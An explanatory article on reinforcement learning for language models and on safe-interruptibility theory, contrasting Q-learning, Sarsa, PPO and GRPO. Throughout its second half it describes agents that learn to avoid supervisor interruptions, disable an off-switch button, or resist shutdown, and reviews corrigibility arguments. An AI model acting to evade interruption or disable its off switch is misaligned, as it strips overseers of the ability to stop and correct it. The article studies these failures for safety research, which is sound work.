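# On-policy and off-policy safety results and the reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

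## What do on-policy and off-policy mean, and how is a language model trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers worked out much of its theory on small problems such as mazes and card games. AI companies now use it in the later stages of training language models, to make them follow instructions and to improve their mathematics and code. Textbooks divide reinforcement learning algorithms into on-policy and off-policy. Between 2016 and 2021, proofs and small experiments showed that some of these algorithms learn to avoid a supervisor's interruptions, or to tamper with their own reward, while others do not. Writers on AI safety often attribute the difference to whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy.

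### States, actions, reward and return

The cliff walk, an example in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), illustrates the basic terms. An *agent*, the program that learns, must cross a grid from a start square to a goal square, with a row of cliff squares between them. The agent's current square is the *state*, and its four moves (up, down, left, right) are the *actions*. Every move brings a *reward* of −1, except that a step into the cliff brings −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The *return* is the total reward that follows an action or a whole attempt. If the shortest route takes thirteen moves, an agent that follows it gets a return of −13. In many problems, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 also reduces the weight of later rewards. In the cliff walk γ is 1, so all rewards count in full.

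A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A common one in small problems is the ε-greedy policy, in which the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. The random choices, called exploration, let the agent learn the value of actions it would otherwise never try.

An agent has to explore, and so behave imperfectly, to discover the best behaviour. It therefore helps to distinguish two policies. The *behaviour policy* produces the training samples, and the *learner policy*, which Sutton and Barto call the target policy, is the one the algorithm updates. Learning is *on-policy* when the algorithm learns about the same policy that produced the samples, and *off-policy* when it learns about one policy from samples that another produced. Sutton and Barto describe on-policy learning as something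 of a compromise, because it finds the best policy among those that keep exploring.

### One term apart: Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are the usual textbook examples of off-policy and on-policy learning. Both keep a table Q(s, a), which holds for each state s and action a an estimate of the return that follows. After each move the algorithm nudges one entry of the table:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

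$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ the next state and α the step size. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. In Q-learning, the maximum is over all actions available in s′, regardless of which one the agent takes next. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call Q-learning off-policy because it can learn the optimal policy while the agent follows a different one.

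An example with invented numbers shows the effect of that term. Suppose the agent is walking along the cliff edge and steps right, from a square where Q(s, right) is −10 to a square nine moves from the goal. In the new square, the table gives −9 for another step right and −113 for a step down, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for walking the whole route again. The agent then explores by stepping down. Q-learning uses the maximum, so its target for the earlier move is −1 − 9 = −10, and the entry for that move stays at −10. Sarsa uses the value of the step down, so its target is −1 − 113 = −114, and with a step size of 0.1 the entry falls from −10 to −20.4.

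Over many attempts, the two tables lead to different routes. Sutton and Barto ran both algorithms on the cliff walk with ε = 0.1, which gives a 10% chance of a random move at each step. Q-learning found the shortest path, right along the edge, and the agent sometimes fell off because it was still exploring. Sarsa found a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward during training. The detour is sensible because a random move points down a quarter of the time and a fall loses 104 more reward than carrying on, so each square along the edge reduces the reward by about 2.6 on average.

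This contrast lasts only while the agent keeps exploring. Q-learning's values converge to those of the optimal policy whatever policy the agent follows, as long as every state-action pair keeps being updated. Sarsa also converges to the optimal policy if, in addition, exploration falls to zero in the limit.

### Bootstrapping and the full return

Q-learning and Sarsa both use *bootstrapping*, which means estimating an action's value from the learner's own estimate of the next state. This matters at least as much as the term on which they differ. Each method adds one observed reward to the table's estimate of everything after it, without waiting for the attempt to end. The Monte Carlo approach instead waits until the end and uses the return that the agent actually observed.

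Monte Carlo and bootstrapped estimates can disagree on the same data. Sutton and Barto give an example with eight episodes. One starts in state A, moves to state B with reward 0, and ends with reward 0. The other seven start in B; six end with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Both methods estimate the value of B as 3/4, since six of the eight visits to B ended with reward 1. The Monte Carlo estimate for A is 0, because the only episode through A returned 0. The bootstrapped estimate for A is 3/4, because A led to B with reward 0 and B's estimated value is 3/4.

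An observed return reflects everything that happened after the action, including accidents. A bootstrapped target uses an estimate in place of later events, so it can leave out an accident, as Q-learning's target does when the agent slips at the cliff edge.

Large problems require a neural network in place of the table, which can make bootstrapping unreliable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, repeats a standard warning that combining off-policy updates, bootstrapping and a function approximator such as a neural network can make value estimates diverge. Attempts to apply Q-learning to language models have also run into trouble. According to *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026), a study of post-training for code models, Snell and colleagues used Q-learning in 2023 to train a value head, an extra output that estimates returns, but generation was unstable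 when they extracted a policy from it. That is one reason why most reinforcement learning on language models adjusts the policy directly.

### A language model as a policy

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This makes it a policy. The other parts of the cliff walk have counterparts too.

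| | Cliff walk | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | the agent's square | the prompt and the text so far |
| Action | one of four moves | the next token |
| Policy | ε-greedy choice from a table | the model's probabilities for the next token |
| Reward | −1 per move, −100 for a fall | usually a single score at the end |
| Rollout | one walk from start to goal | one complete attempt, from prompt to final answer or last tool call |

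The next state is the old text plus the new token, so the transition is deterministic unless the model uses tools, whose output also enters the text. The score comes from a reward model (a second network trained to predict human judgments) or from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a sum is right. Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that practitioners set γ to 1 because the score applies to the whole completion and there is no principled reason to give early tokens less of it. For the same reason, many implementations treat the whole completion as one action with one reward.

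Another difference is that the agent at the cliff starts with an empty table, whereas a language model starts with a *pretrained prior*, the behaviour it already has before reinforcement learning.

### The policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods change the model's parameters, written θ, in the direction that raises the expected reward. For a prompt x, let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model produces the completion y, and R(y) the reward for it. The objective is a sum over all possible completions:

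$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on θ, so the gradient is $\sum_y R(y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Nobody can compute a sum over every possible text. But the chain rule gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, hence $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, and the substitution turns the sum into an average over texts that the model itself writes:

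$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The probability of a completion is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. So

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[ R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token t. If the rollout includes tool calls, the tool's responses have probabilities too, but these do not depend on θ and drop out of the gradient. The recipe is then to sample some completions, score them, and make every token of a completion more likely in proportion to its score. Its name is REINFORCE.

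Every modern version subtracts a fixed number b, the baseline, from R(y) to make the gradient estimate much less noisy. This does not change the estimate's average, because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi] = \sum_y \nabla \pi = \nabla 1 = 0$. The difference R(y) − b is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the completion did than expected. Training makes completions that beat the baseline more likely and the rest less likely.

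The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ in the formula requires the samples to come from the current model, so the policy gradient, as derived, is an on-policy method. The formula contains no estimate of the next state's value and no maximum over next actions, so it lacks the term that separates Q-learning from Sarsa.

### Importance weights and clipping

Training is hard to keep on-policy because every update changes the model, so rollouts collected before the update strictly speaking come from a different policy. An *importance weight* corrects for this. If the behaviour policy b produced the text and π is the policy being trained, weighting each sample y by π(y)/b(y) restores the right average, since $\sum_y b(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{b(y)}\,f(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,f(y)$ for any quantity f. The behaviour policy must give some probability to everything the learner might produce, or some of the learner's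 possible outputs will never be sampled and can't be reweighted.

For one token the weight is a simple ratio. For a whole rollout it is the product of the ratios of all its tokens. Take an invented rollout of three tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Whole rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy's probability | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Learner's probability | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.0275 |
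| Importance weight | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Each ratio capped to 0.8–1.2 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.06 |

The learner is now less likely to write this text than the behaviour policy was, so the rollout should count for 0.69 of a sample.

Products of this kind can become extremely large or small as rollouts get longer. If the learner gives each token 1% more probability than the behaviour policy did, the weight of a thousand-token rollout is about 21,000; if it gives 1% less, the weight is about 1/23,000. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a few rollouts can then outweigh all the others. Sutton and Barto give an example with one state and two actions in which the plain weighted average had not converged to the true value of 1 after millions of episodes in any of ten separate runs.

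The usual way to limit the variance of the weight or ratio is *clipping*, which caps its value but introduces bias. The last line of the table shows how large this bias can be. Capping each ratio raises the product from 0.69 to 1.06, so a rollout that should count for less than one sample counts for slightly more than one.

### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, builds clipping into the objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several passes over each batch of samples, because sampling is expensive. With $\rho_t$ for the importance weight of a single action and $\hat A_t$ for its estimated advantage, their objective is

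$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[ \min\big( \rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t \big) \big]$$

with ε = 0.2 as a typical value (this ε has nothing to do with exploration). PPO does not multiply the ratios together; each token has its own. If the rollout in the table earned a positive advantage, token 1 gets an ordinary push upwards. Token 2 gets none, because its ratio of 1.25 has already passed the upper limit. Token 3 has become less likely although the rollout went well, and the minimum picks the unclipped term, so it gets the push in full. With a negative advantage, tokens 1 and 2 get a push downwards and token 3 gets none. Clipping thus stops an update only where the policy has already moved far enough in the desired direction.

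Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint. At the first update on a fresh batch, ρ is 1, so the clipped objective has the same gradient as the plain policy gradient.

PPO estimates the advantage with a second network, the value function V(s), which predicts the return from each state. It computes $\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ at each step and sums these terms from step t onward, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step. The parameter λ controls how much PPO bootstraps. At λ = 1, on a rollout that runs to its end, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave the observed return minus V(s_t). When PPO does bootstrap, it uses an estimate of the return of the policy that produced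 the data, including that policy's exploration. It takes no maximum over actions, so it is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, has no learned value function at all. For a language model the value function is typically another network of about the same size, and it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

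$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout gets this same number, which replaces PPO's $\hat A_t$ in the clipped objective. A penalty also discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. In this outcome-only form, GRPO does not bootstrap, and its whole training signal comes from the observed reward.

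If one rollout in a group of four is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right one has an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58 each. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question to train its 7-billion-parameter model, and a single success among 64 has an advantage of 7.9. Lambert notes that some researchers would remove the division because of this weighting, though the questions it favours may be the hardest ones, where the signal is most useful.

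### What "off-policy" means for a language model

In work on language models, the meaning of "off-policy" has shifted. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) calls training off-policy if the rollouts or texts come from any source other than the current model, such as a human expert, another model or an earlier version of the same one. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues, 2025) classes GRPO as on-policy when it uses each batch for one update and refreshes the sampling model after every update, and as off-policy when it reuses a batch or refreshes the sampler less often. By that standard, the *DeepSeekMath* run was on-policy because it made one update per batch, so there was no mismatch between the sampling model and the current model for its importance weights to correct. Most current practice is less strict, and Lambert describes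 policy-gradient algorithms as on-policy in derivation but slightly off-policy in use.

Q-learning is off-policy in a stronger sense than off-policy GRPO. Its update estimates the value of a policy that never explores, using data from one that does, and this would be true even if the data were fresh. Off-policy GRPO uses slightly outdated samples, and its importance weights are meant to bring the estimate closer to what the current model's own samples would have given. Classical off-policy policy-gradient methods, as *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes them, also try to recover some quantity of the learner policy from another policy's data. Two algorithms can therefore both be called off-policy even if only one has the separate target policy that made Q-learning ignore the fall at the cliff edge.

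The distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning matters for safety because Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, while Sarsa is not unless modified. A safely interruptible algorithm learns, despite interruptions, the policy that would be best if none ever came again. Q-learning and Sarsa both bootstrap from a table of action values, whereas language models learn through PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms, which follow a policy gradient over sampled rollouts. Does the distinction still help predict whether a language model will learn to avoid interruption or exploit its reward, and if not, what does?

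## What did the tabular results on interruption prove?

Orseau and Armstrong begin with a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, which earns 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, which earns 1 because that job matters more. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Ignoring the time the robot needs to get outside, a trip is worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so a robot that learns from its rewards will settle on sorting boxes. The designers set the rewards correctly, but the rescues have become part of the task the robot learns.

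The same process can teach an agent to interfere with its off switch, even if the agent has no idea what the switch is for. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, describe how this could happen. A robot that sometimes tries random actions happens to block access to the switch. That attempt lasts longer and earns more reward because nobody can stop it, so the robot then favours actions that block the switch.

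The obvious fixes also have problems. Compensating the agent for lost reward requires exactly the right amount, which Riedl and Harrison consider hard to compute. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows with a small example that deleting the interrupted episodes introduces a different bias.

### Interruption as a change to the agent

Orseau and Armstrong define an interruption scheme by three things. An initiation function I gives a number between 0 and 1 for each situation, according to whether it calls for an interruption. A robot might have I = 1 at the edge of a cliff, or whenever an operator sends a stop signal. A probability θ, which can change over time, limits how often the interruption then takes effect. Finally, a replacement policy π^INT takes over, for example by stepping back from the cliff or stopping all movement. In a state s, the policy that the agent actually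 follows is a mixture of π^INT and its own policy π, the *base policy*:

$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta\, I(s)\, \pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta\, I(s))\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

If I(s) = 1 and θ = 0.9, the replacement policy chooses the action nine times out of ten.

The numbers θ and I describe how likely the agent is to switch to the replacement policy once someone has pressed the button, not how likely a person is to press it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore count them as part of the agent rather than its environment.

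The proofs depend mainly on this choice. A reinforcement learning algorithm is supposed to learn how its environment behaves. If being carried indoors is part of that environment, like the rain, then staying inside is the best policy for the task, and an algorithm that learns to stay inside is working correctly. If an interruption only replaces the robot's own action, the task stays the same. The samples then come from one policy while the designers want the agent to learn another, and an off-policy algorithm can do that.

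This condition did not hold in an experiment by Riedl and Harrison. They trained a tabular Q-learning agent on a small grid, where it earned 10 points for each step on a goal square and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and occasionally touched a button, and a remote control then moved the agent away from the goal. The agent could also disable the button. Over 10,000 attempts of 1,000 steps each, it learned to walk to the button, disable it and return to the goal, which earned 9,945 points in an attempt. An agent trained without interruptions scored 9,967 if the person didn't use the button, but only 5,655 if the person started using it after training. Because the remote control acted like part of the grid, Q-learning learned to prevent its use even though the algorithm is off-policy.

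The learner must also record the action the robot actually took. If the replacement policy makes the robot stop, that action is "stop". If the learner instead records the action the robot would otherwise have chosen, it will wrongly attribute the lost reward to that action.

### What counts as safe

Adding the replacement policy after training makes a finished policy interruptible without making it any worse when no interruption comes. Interruptions during training are harder to handle because they can keep the agent from exploring enough and can change what it learns from the experience it does get.

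The formal definition of *safely interruptible* compares two futures. Suppose that the agent has been learning with interruptions up to time t and is now in state $s_t$. From there, let it follow its base policy π with no further interruptions, and compare the expected return with that of the best possible policy π\*, also without interruptions. The algorithm is safely interruptible if the gap disappears in the long run:

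$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \big[ V^{\pi^*}(s_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t) \big] = 0$$

This must hold for every initiation function and every replacement policy, with some sequence of θ that tends to 1. A weaker version only requires the average gap over time to go to zero.

The test evaluates the policy that remains when the interruptions stop. It doesn't measure whether the agent obeys an interruption, because the scheme forces the replacement action on the agent. The warehouse robot fails because it would stay indoors sorting boxes even on a dry day with nobody there to carry it in.

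### The two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong use an environment with two states and two actions to prove that the best way to collect reward under interruptions can fail this test. The agent starts in state s₁, where action a earns 1 and leads to s₂, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁. In s₂, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. Interruptions occur only in s₂, where they force the agent to take b with probability θ. The discount factor γ is 0.5, so a reward counts half as much with each step of delay.

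Without interruptions, the best policy always takes a. It earns 1 at every step, so its value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. A policy that always takes b in s₁ earns 0.9 at every step, so its value is 1.8.

When θ is 0.5, the policy that always tries to take a earns 1 on the first step and moves to s₂. On the second step it earns 1 only half the time, so that step contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Even if there were no interruptions after that, the remaining steps would contribute 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5, for a total of 1.75. The true value is lower because interruptions continue. The policy that always takes b never enters s₂, so it is never interrupted and still gets 1.8.

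Avoidance therefore earns more when interruptions are frequent enough. The same calculation for any θ gives an upper limit of 2 − θ/2 for the policy that tries to take a. Once θ exceeds 0.4, this limit is below the 1.8 that avoidance earns, and it falls to 1.5 as θ approaches 1. But if the interruptions stopped, the avoiding policy would go on earning 1.8 indefinitely where 2 was available, so it fails even the weaker version of the test.

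The agent loses almost nothing per step by staying in s₁, so it has a strong incentive to avoid s₂. If b earned 0.4 instead of 0.9, the policy of avoiding s₂ would be worth only 0.8. The first step towards s₂ earns 1 by itself, so going there would still be better even under constant interruption.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Suppose that an agent has learned the correct values for the task before the interruptions begin. Both states are then worth 2. In s₂ the table has 2 for action a and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for action b. In s₁ it has 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b, so the agent takes a.

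Interruptions do not change Q-learning's targets. When an interruption forces b in s₂, the reward of 0 affects only the entry for b in s₂, which was already 1. The entry for a in s₁ depends on the highest value in s₂, which is still the 2 for action a, so its target remains 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 however often interruptions occur. Interruptions change only which entries the algorithm updates and how often, so Q-learning's known convergence proof carries over as long as the agent still gets to try every action in every state.

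Sarsa updates the entry for a in s₁ with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If there is no interruption, the target is again 2. If an interruption forces b, the target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With θ = 0.5 the average is 1.75, which is less than the 1.9 for b, so the agent starts to stay in s₁. The value of b then settles at 1.8, because staying in s₁ is now worth 1.8 instead of 2, and the value of a falls a little further for the same reason.

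| Algorithm (θ = 0.5) | Value of a in s₁ | Value of b in s₁ | Choice in s₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | a |
| Sarsa | below 1.75 | 1.8 | b |
| Safe Sarsa | 2 | 1.9 | a |

Sarsa does not meet the definition of safe interruptibility, although without interruptions it converges to the optimal policy as exploration fades. It learns the value of the policy the agent is following, so an interruption affects its updates much as a random slip at the cliff edge does. Exploration can fade to zero, but the definition requires the probability of interruption to rise towards 1, so interruptions continue to affect the values Sarsa learns.

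*Safe Sarsa*, the repaired version, changes a single term. After reaching the next state, the algorithm draws an action from the agent's own uninterrupted policy and uses the value of that action in the update, whatever the agent actually does:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

In the example, an interruption in s₂ still forces the agent to take b, but the action drawn from π is nearly always a. So the target for a in s₁ is nearly always 2, and becomes exactly 2 in the limit as exploration fades. Without interruptions, Safe Sarsa is the same as ordinary Sarsa.

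The repair works because Sarsa bootstraps. It can use the table's value for the action the agent would have taken, even though that action never happened. A method that waits for the observed return has no such value to use.

### What the proofs assume

The theorems for Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa assume a finite set of states and actions, a table entry for each state-action pair, and that every state can be reached from every other. Rewards must be bounded, and the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The base policy must explore less and less, but the agent must still try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. The reward function must also be correct for the task, because safe interruptibility is defined relative to the optimal policy under that reward. If the reward is wrong, a safely interruptible agent will learn the wrong behaviour just as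 it would without interruptions.

The need for exploration is the reason for θ. If an interruption came every time the agent entered s₂, it would never take a there and could not learn what a is worth. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ rise towards 1 slowly enough to leave some uninterrupted visits. One schedule that they prove sufficient is

$$\theta(s) = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

where n(s) counts the visits to state s and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1, with exploration shrinking at the same rate. With c′ = 1, the interruption takes effect 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% of the time after 10,000. A second schedule depends on the logarithm of the total number of steps and is far slower. With the constant at 1 again, it reaches 90% after about 22,000 steps and would need about 10⁴³ to reach 99%.

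An emergency stop that fails one time in ten is unreliable, but a smaller constant reduces the failure rate, and the proof holds for any c′ above zero. With c′ = 0.01, the stop works at least 99% of the time from the first visit, though the agent then rarely learns anything about its own choices in the states where interruptions occur. All these guarantees hold only in the limit, so they don't establish how much bias remains after any given amount of training.

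The proofs also assume that the current state contains everything the agent needs to choose well. If an agent has a memory, an interruption can affect its later choices. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulated drones whose neural networks keep a running summary of past observations. Temporary overrides by a supervisor degraded that summary and made collisions more likely after the drone regained control. The best redesigned network reduced those collisions by 74%. The paper notes that work on safe interruptibility covers interruptions during training but not after deployment.

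Orseau and Armstrong also study a theoretical agent that does not rely on tables and learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. The agent is uncomputable, so nobody could build it, but with small changes it passes the weaker version of the test.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the question to several agents that learn at the same time, where one self-driving car, for example, can learn from another's interruptions. They proved that Q-learners that see only their own actions are no longer safely interruptible in this setting. They also proved that discarding every step on which any agent was interrupted restores the property, provided that the agents receive a signal when an interruption happens.

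### An agent that expects to be switched off

Newspapers called the 2016 result Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider that misleading, because installing an off switch is easy and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, objected in the online encyclopedia Arbital that interruptibility changes only what an algorithm learns after an actual interruption. It does not cover an intelligent system that works out that it must keep running to achieve some future outcome, and resists before anyone has ever switched it off. Such a system would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible.

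The two-state example supports the objection. An agent that knew about the interruptions in s₂ and planned to maximize reward would choose b from the start. This is the avoiding policy, which the paper proves is not safely interruptible. Q-learning avoids learning this policy only because its updates assume that the agent will be free to take the best action at the next step. That assumption is false under the interruption scheme, and the safety result depends on the algorithm never correcting it.

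Orseau and Armstrong offered their uncomputable agent as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown reduces its expected reward. It does refute the claim that every sufficiently capable reward-maximizing agent must resist. But it plans with models of the environment in which its chosen actions are always carried out. It predicts the world extremely well but does not represent its own interruption, so it is weak evidence about how a system that knows it has an off switch would behave.

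*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) addresses that kind of system directly. In it, a person can press a robot's off switch, and the robot can disable the switch. The robot's goal is to maximize the person's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is and treats a press of the switch as evidence about it. If the person is rational and presses the switch only when that improves things, the robot has no reason to disable it. The robot accepts shutdown because of what it learns from the press, whereas the Q-learning agent learns as though it will never be interrupted again.

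Interruptibility is also only one part of *corrigibility*, an agent's tendency to help its operators correct or replace it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) class interruptibility as a variant of utility indifference, an older proposal that compensates an agent so that it has nothing to gain or lose from a shutdown instruction. They point out that an indifferent agent might not preserve a shutdown mechanism that it uses only during shutdown, and might create other agents that resist correction.

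Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the 2016 paper among the formal results that people use against the claim that agents which accept shutdown are difficult to design. The paper supports only part of that argument, because it removes just one way in which an agent could come to avoid shutdown, namely learning from past interruptions. The meaning of "interruptibility" has also changed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses it for the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. A learning algorithm can satisfy the 2016 definition without giving anyone that ability.

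### What the authors left open

Orseau and Armstrong ask whether θ could approach 1 faster without losing the convergence guarantees. They also mention scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. In that case the agent should plan for the interruption and finish or secure its work beforehand, which is the opposite of what their definition requires. They suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

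For language models, the most important open question is whether all policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of learning a table of action values, can easily be made safely interruptible. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) calls this unclear and cites two works as examples, one of them Williams's 1992 paper on REINFORCE, the method from which PPO and GRPO descend. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, later proved that a policy search which looks only at total reward does adapt to interruptions.

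An off-policy method does not necessarily learn the correct action values. Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* examines methods that learn from observed returns while the behaviour policy changes over time, as it does when θ rises. It shows that these methods can fail to reach the correct values even if the agent generates every possible episode infinitely often, though they succeed under certain conditions.

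## Is on-policy versus off-policy really what decides the outcome?

The 2016 theorems cover a few algorithms. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) states more generally that off-policy algorithms are indifferent to interruptions, while on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa and policy gradient adapt to them. The paper also tests this claim with neural networks in a set of small environments that researchers still use.

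Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten squares with two scoring rules. The agent learns from a reward function, while a hidden performance function measures what the designers want. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for every step, and an attempt lasts at most 100 steps.

### The off switch and the whisky

In the off-switch environment, the agent must walk down a narrow corridor to reach the goal. One tile in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting the agent, which then stays there, losing 1 point per step, until the attempt ends. A button elsewhere in the grid disables the interruption. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment, the direct route takes 8 steps and returns 42, while the detour to the button takes 12 and returns 38. An interrupted attempt returns −100,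 so the direct route averages −29, and an agent that maximizes reward will press the button. The performance function counts only attempts without an interruption, so by that measure the direct route is better by 4.

The whisky environment tests for the opposite behaviour. A flask of whisky stands between the agent and a pile of gold worth 50. Drinking it earns 5, but from then on the agent moves at random 90% of the time. The detour around the flask takes 6 steps and returns 44. The straight path through the flask would return 51 if drinking did not affect the agent's moves, but in practice it returns about 1. A good agent should therefore account for its future random moves and avoid the whisky.

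Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C is an on-policy method that combines a policy gradient with a learned value function. Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning with a neural network that learns from a store of the latest 10,000 transitions. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow did not, as the theory predicted. The whisky test doesn't suit A2C, which doesn't explore by ε-greedy choice, so Leike and colleagues compared Rainbow with a version that used the Sarsa update. Ordinary Rainbow drank the whisky and the Sarsa version walked around it.

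These results fit the claim, but they depended on two implementation choices. One was which action the learner recorded. When an interruption replaced the agent's "left" with "up", Rainbow had to update its estimate for "up", and Leike and colleagues had to change their code to make it do so.

### The effect of return length

The other choice was the length of the return. Rainbow normally adds up several observed rewards before it bootstraps. Leike and colleagues switched this off to prevent "partial on-policy behavior", because with three-step returns the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Changing this one setting reversed the result, even though the algorithm was still Q-learning with a store of old data.

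The two-state example from the 2016 paper shows why. Interruptions force the agent to take b in s₂ half the time, but one-step Q-learning still gives action a in s₁ a target of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. A two-step version uses the reward that the agent actually received in s₂, written r₂, and only then consults the table:

$$1 + 0.5\, r_2 + 0.25 \times 2$$

This is 2 if the agent chose a, which earns 1 there, and 1.5 if an interruption forced b, which earns nothing. The average of 1.75 is less than the value of staying in s₁, so two-step Q-learning learns to avoid s₂, as Sarsa does.

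*Revisiting Peng's Q($\lambda$) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (Kozuno, Tang and colleagues, 2021) analyses the general behaviour of one such method, which averages returns of all lengths. The parameter λ sets how much weight the longer returns get. If the behaviour policy μ stays fixed, the method converges to the values of the best policy of the form λμ + (1 − λ)π, not to the optimal values. It is as though μ would go on making a share λ of all future decisions. If μ includes a supervisor's interruptions, that share includes them too. *Off-policy Distributional Q($\lambda$)* (2024) notes the same kind of bias when the algorithm learns a whole distribution of returns, as Rainbow does.

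Kozuno and colleagues also prove that the method reaches an optimal policy if the behaviour policy gradually follows the learner's. Interruptions break that condition because the supervisor keeps overriding the agent, however well the agent has learned.

Long returns do not always have this effect. An older method, Watkins's Q(λ), stops adding observed rewards as soon as the agent takes an action that doesn't have the highest value in the agent's table. In the example, a forced b would end the sum at once, the method would use the table's value for s₂, and the target would be 2 again. But Kozuno and colleagues report that methods without this cut-off have consistently done better in large applications. The setting that performs best is therefore the one that makes Q-learning sensitive to interruption.

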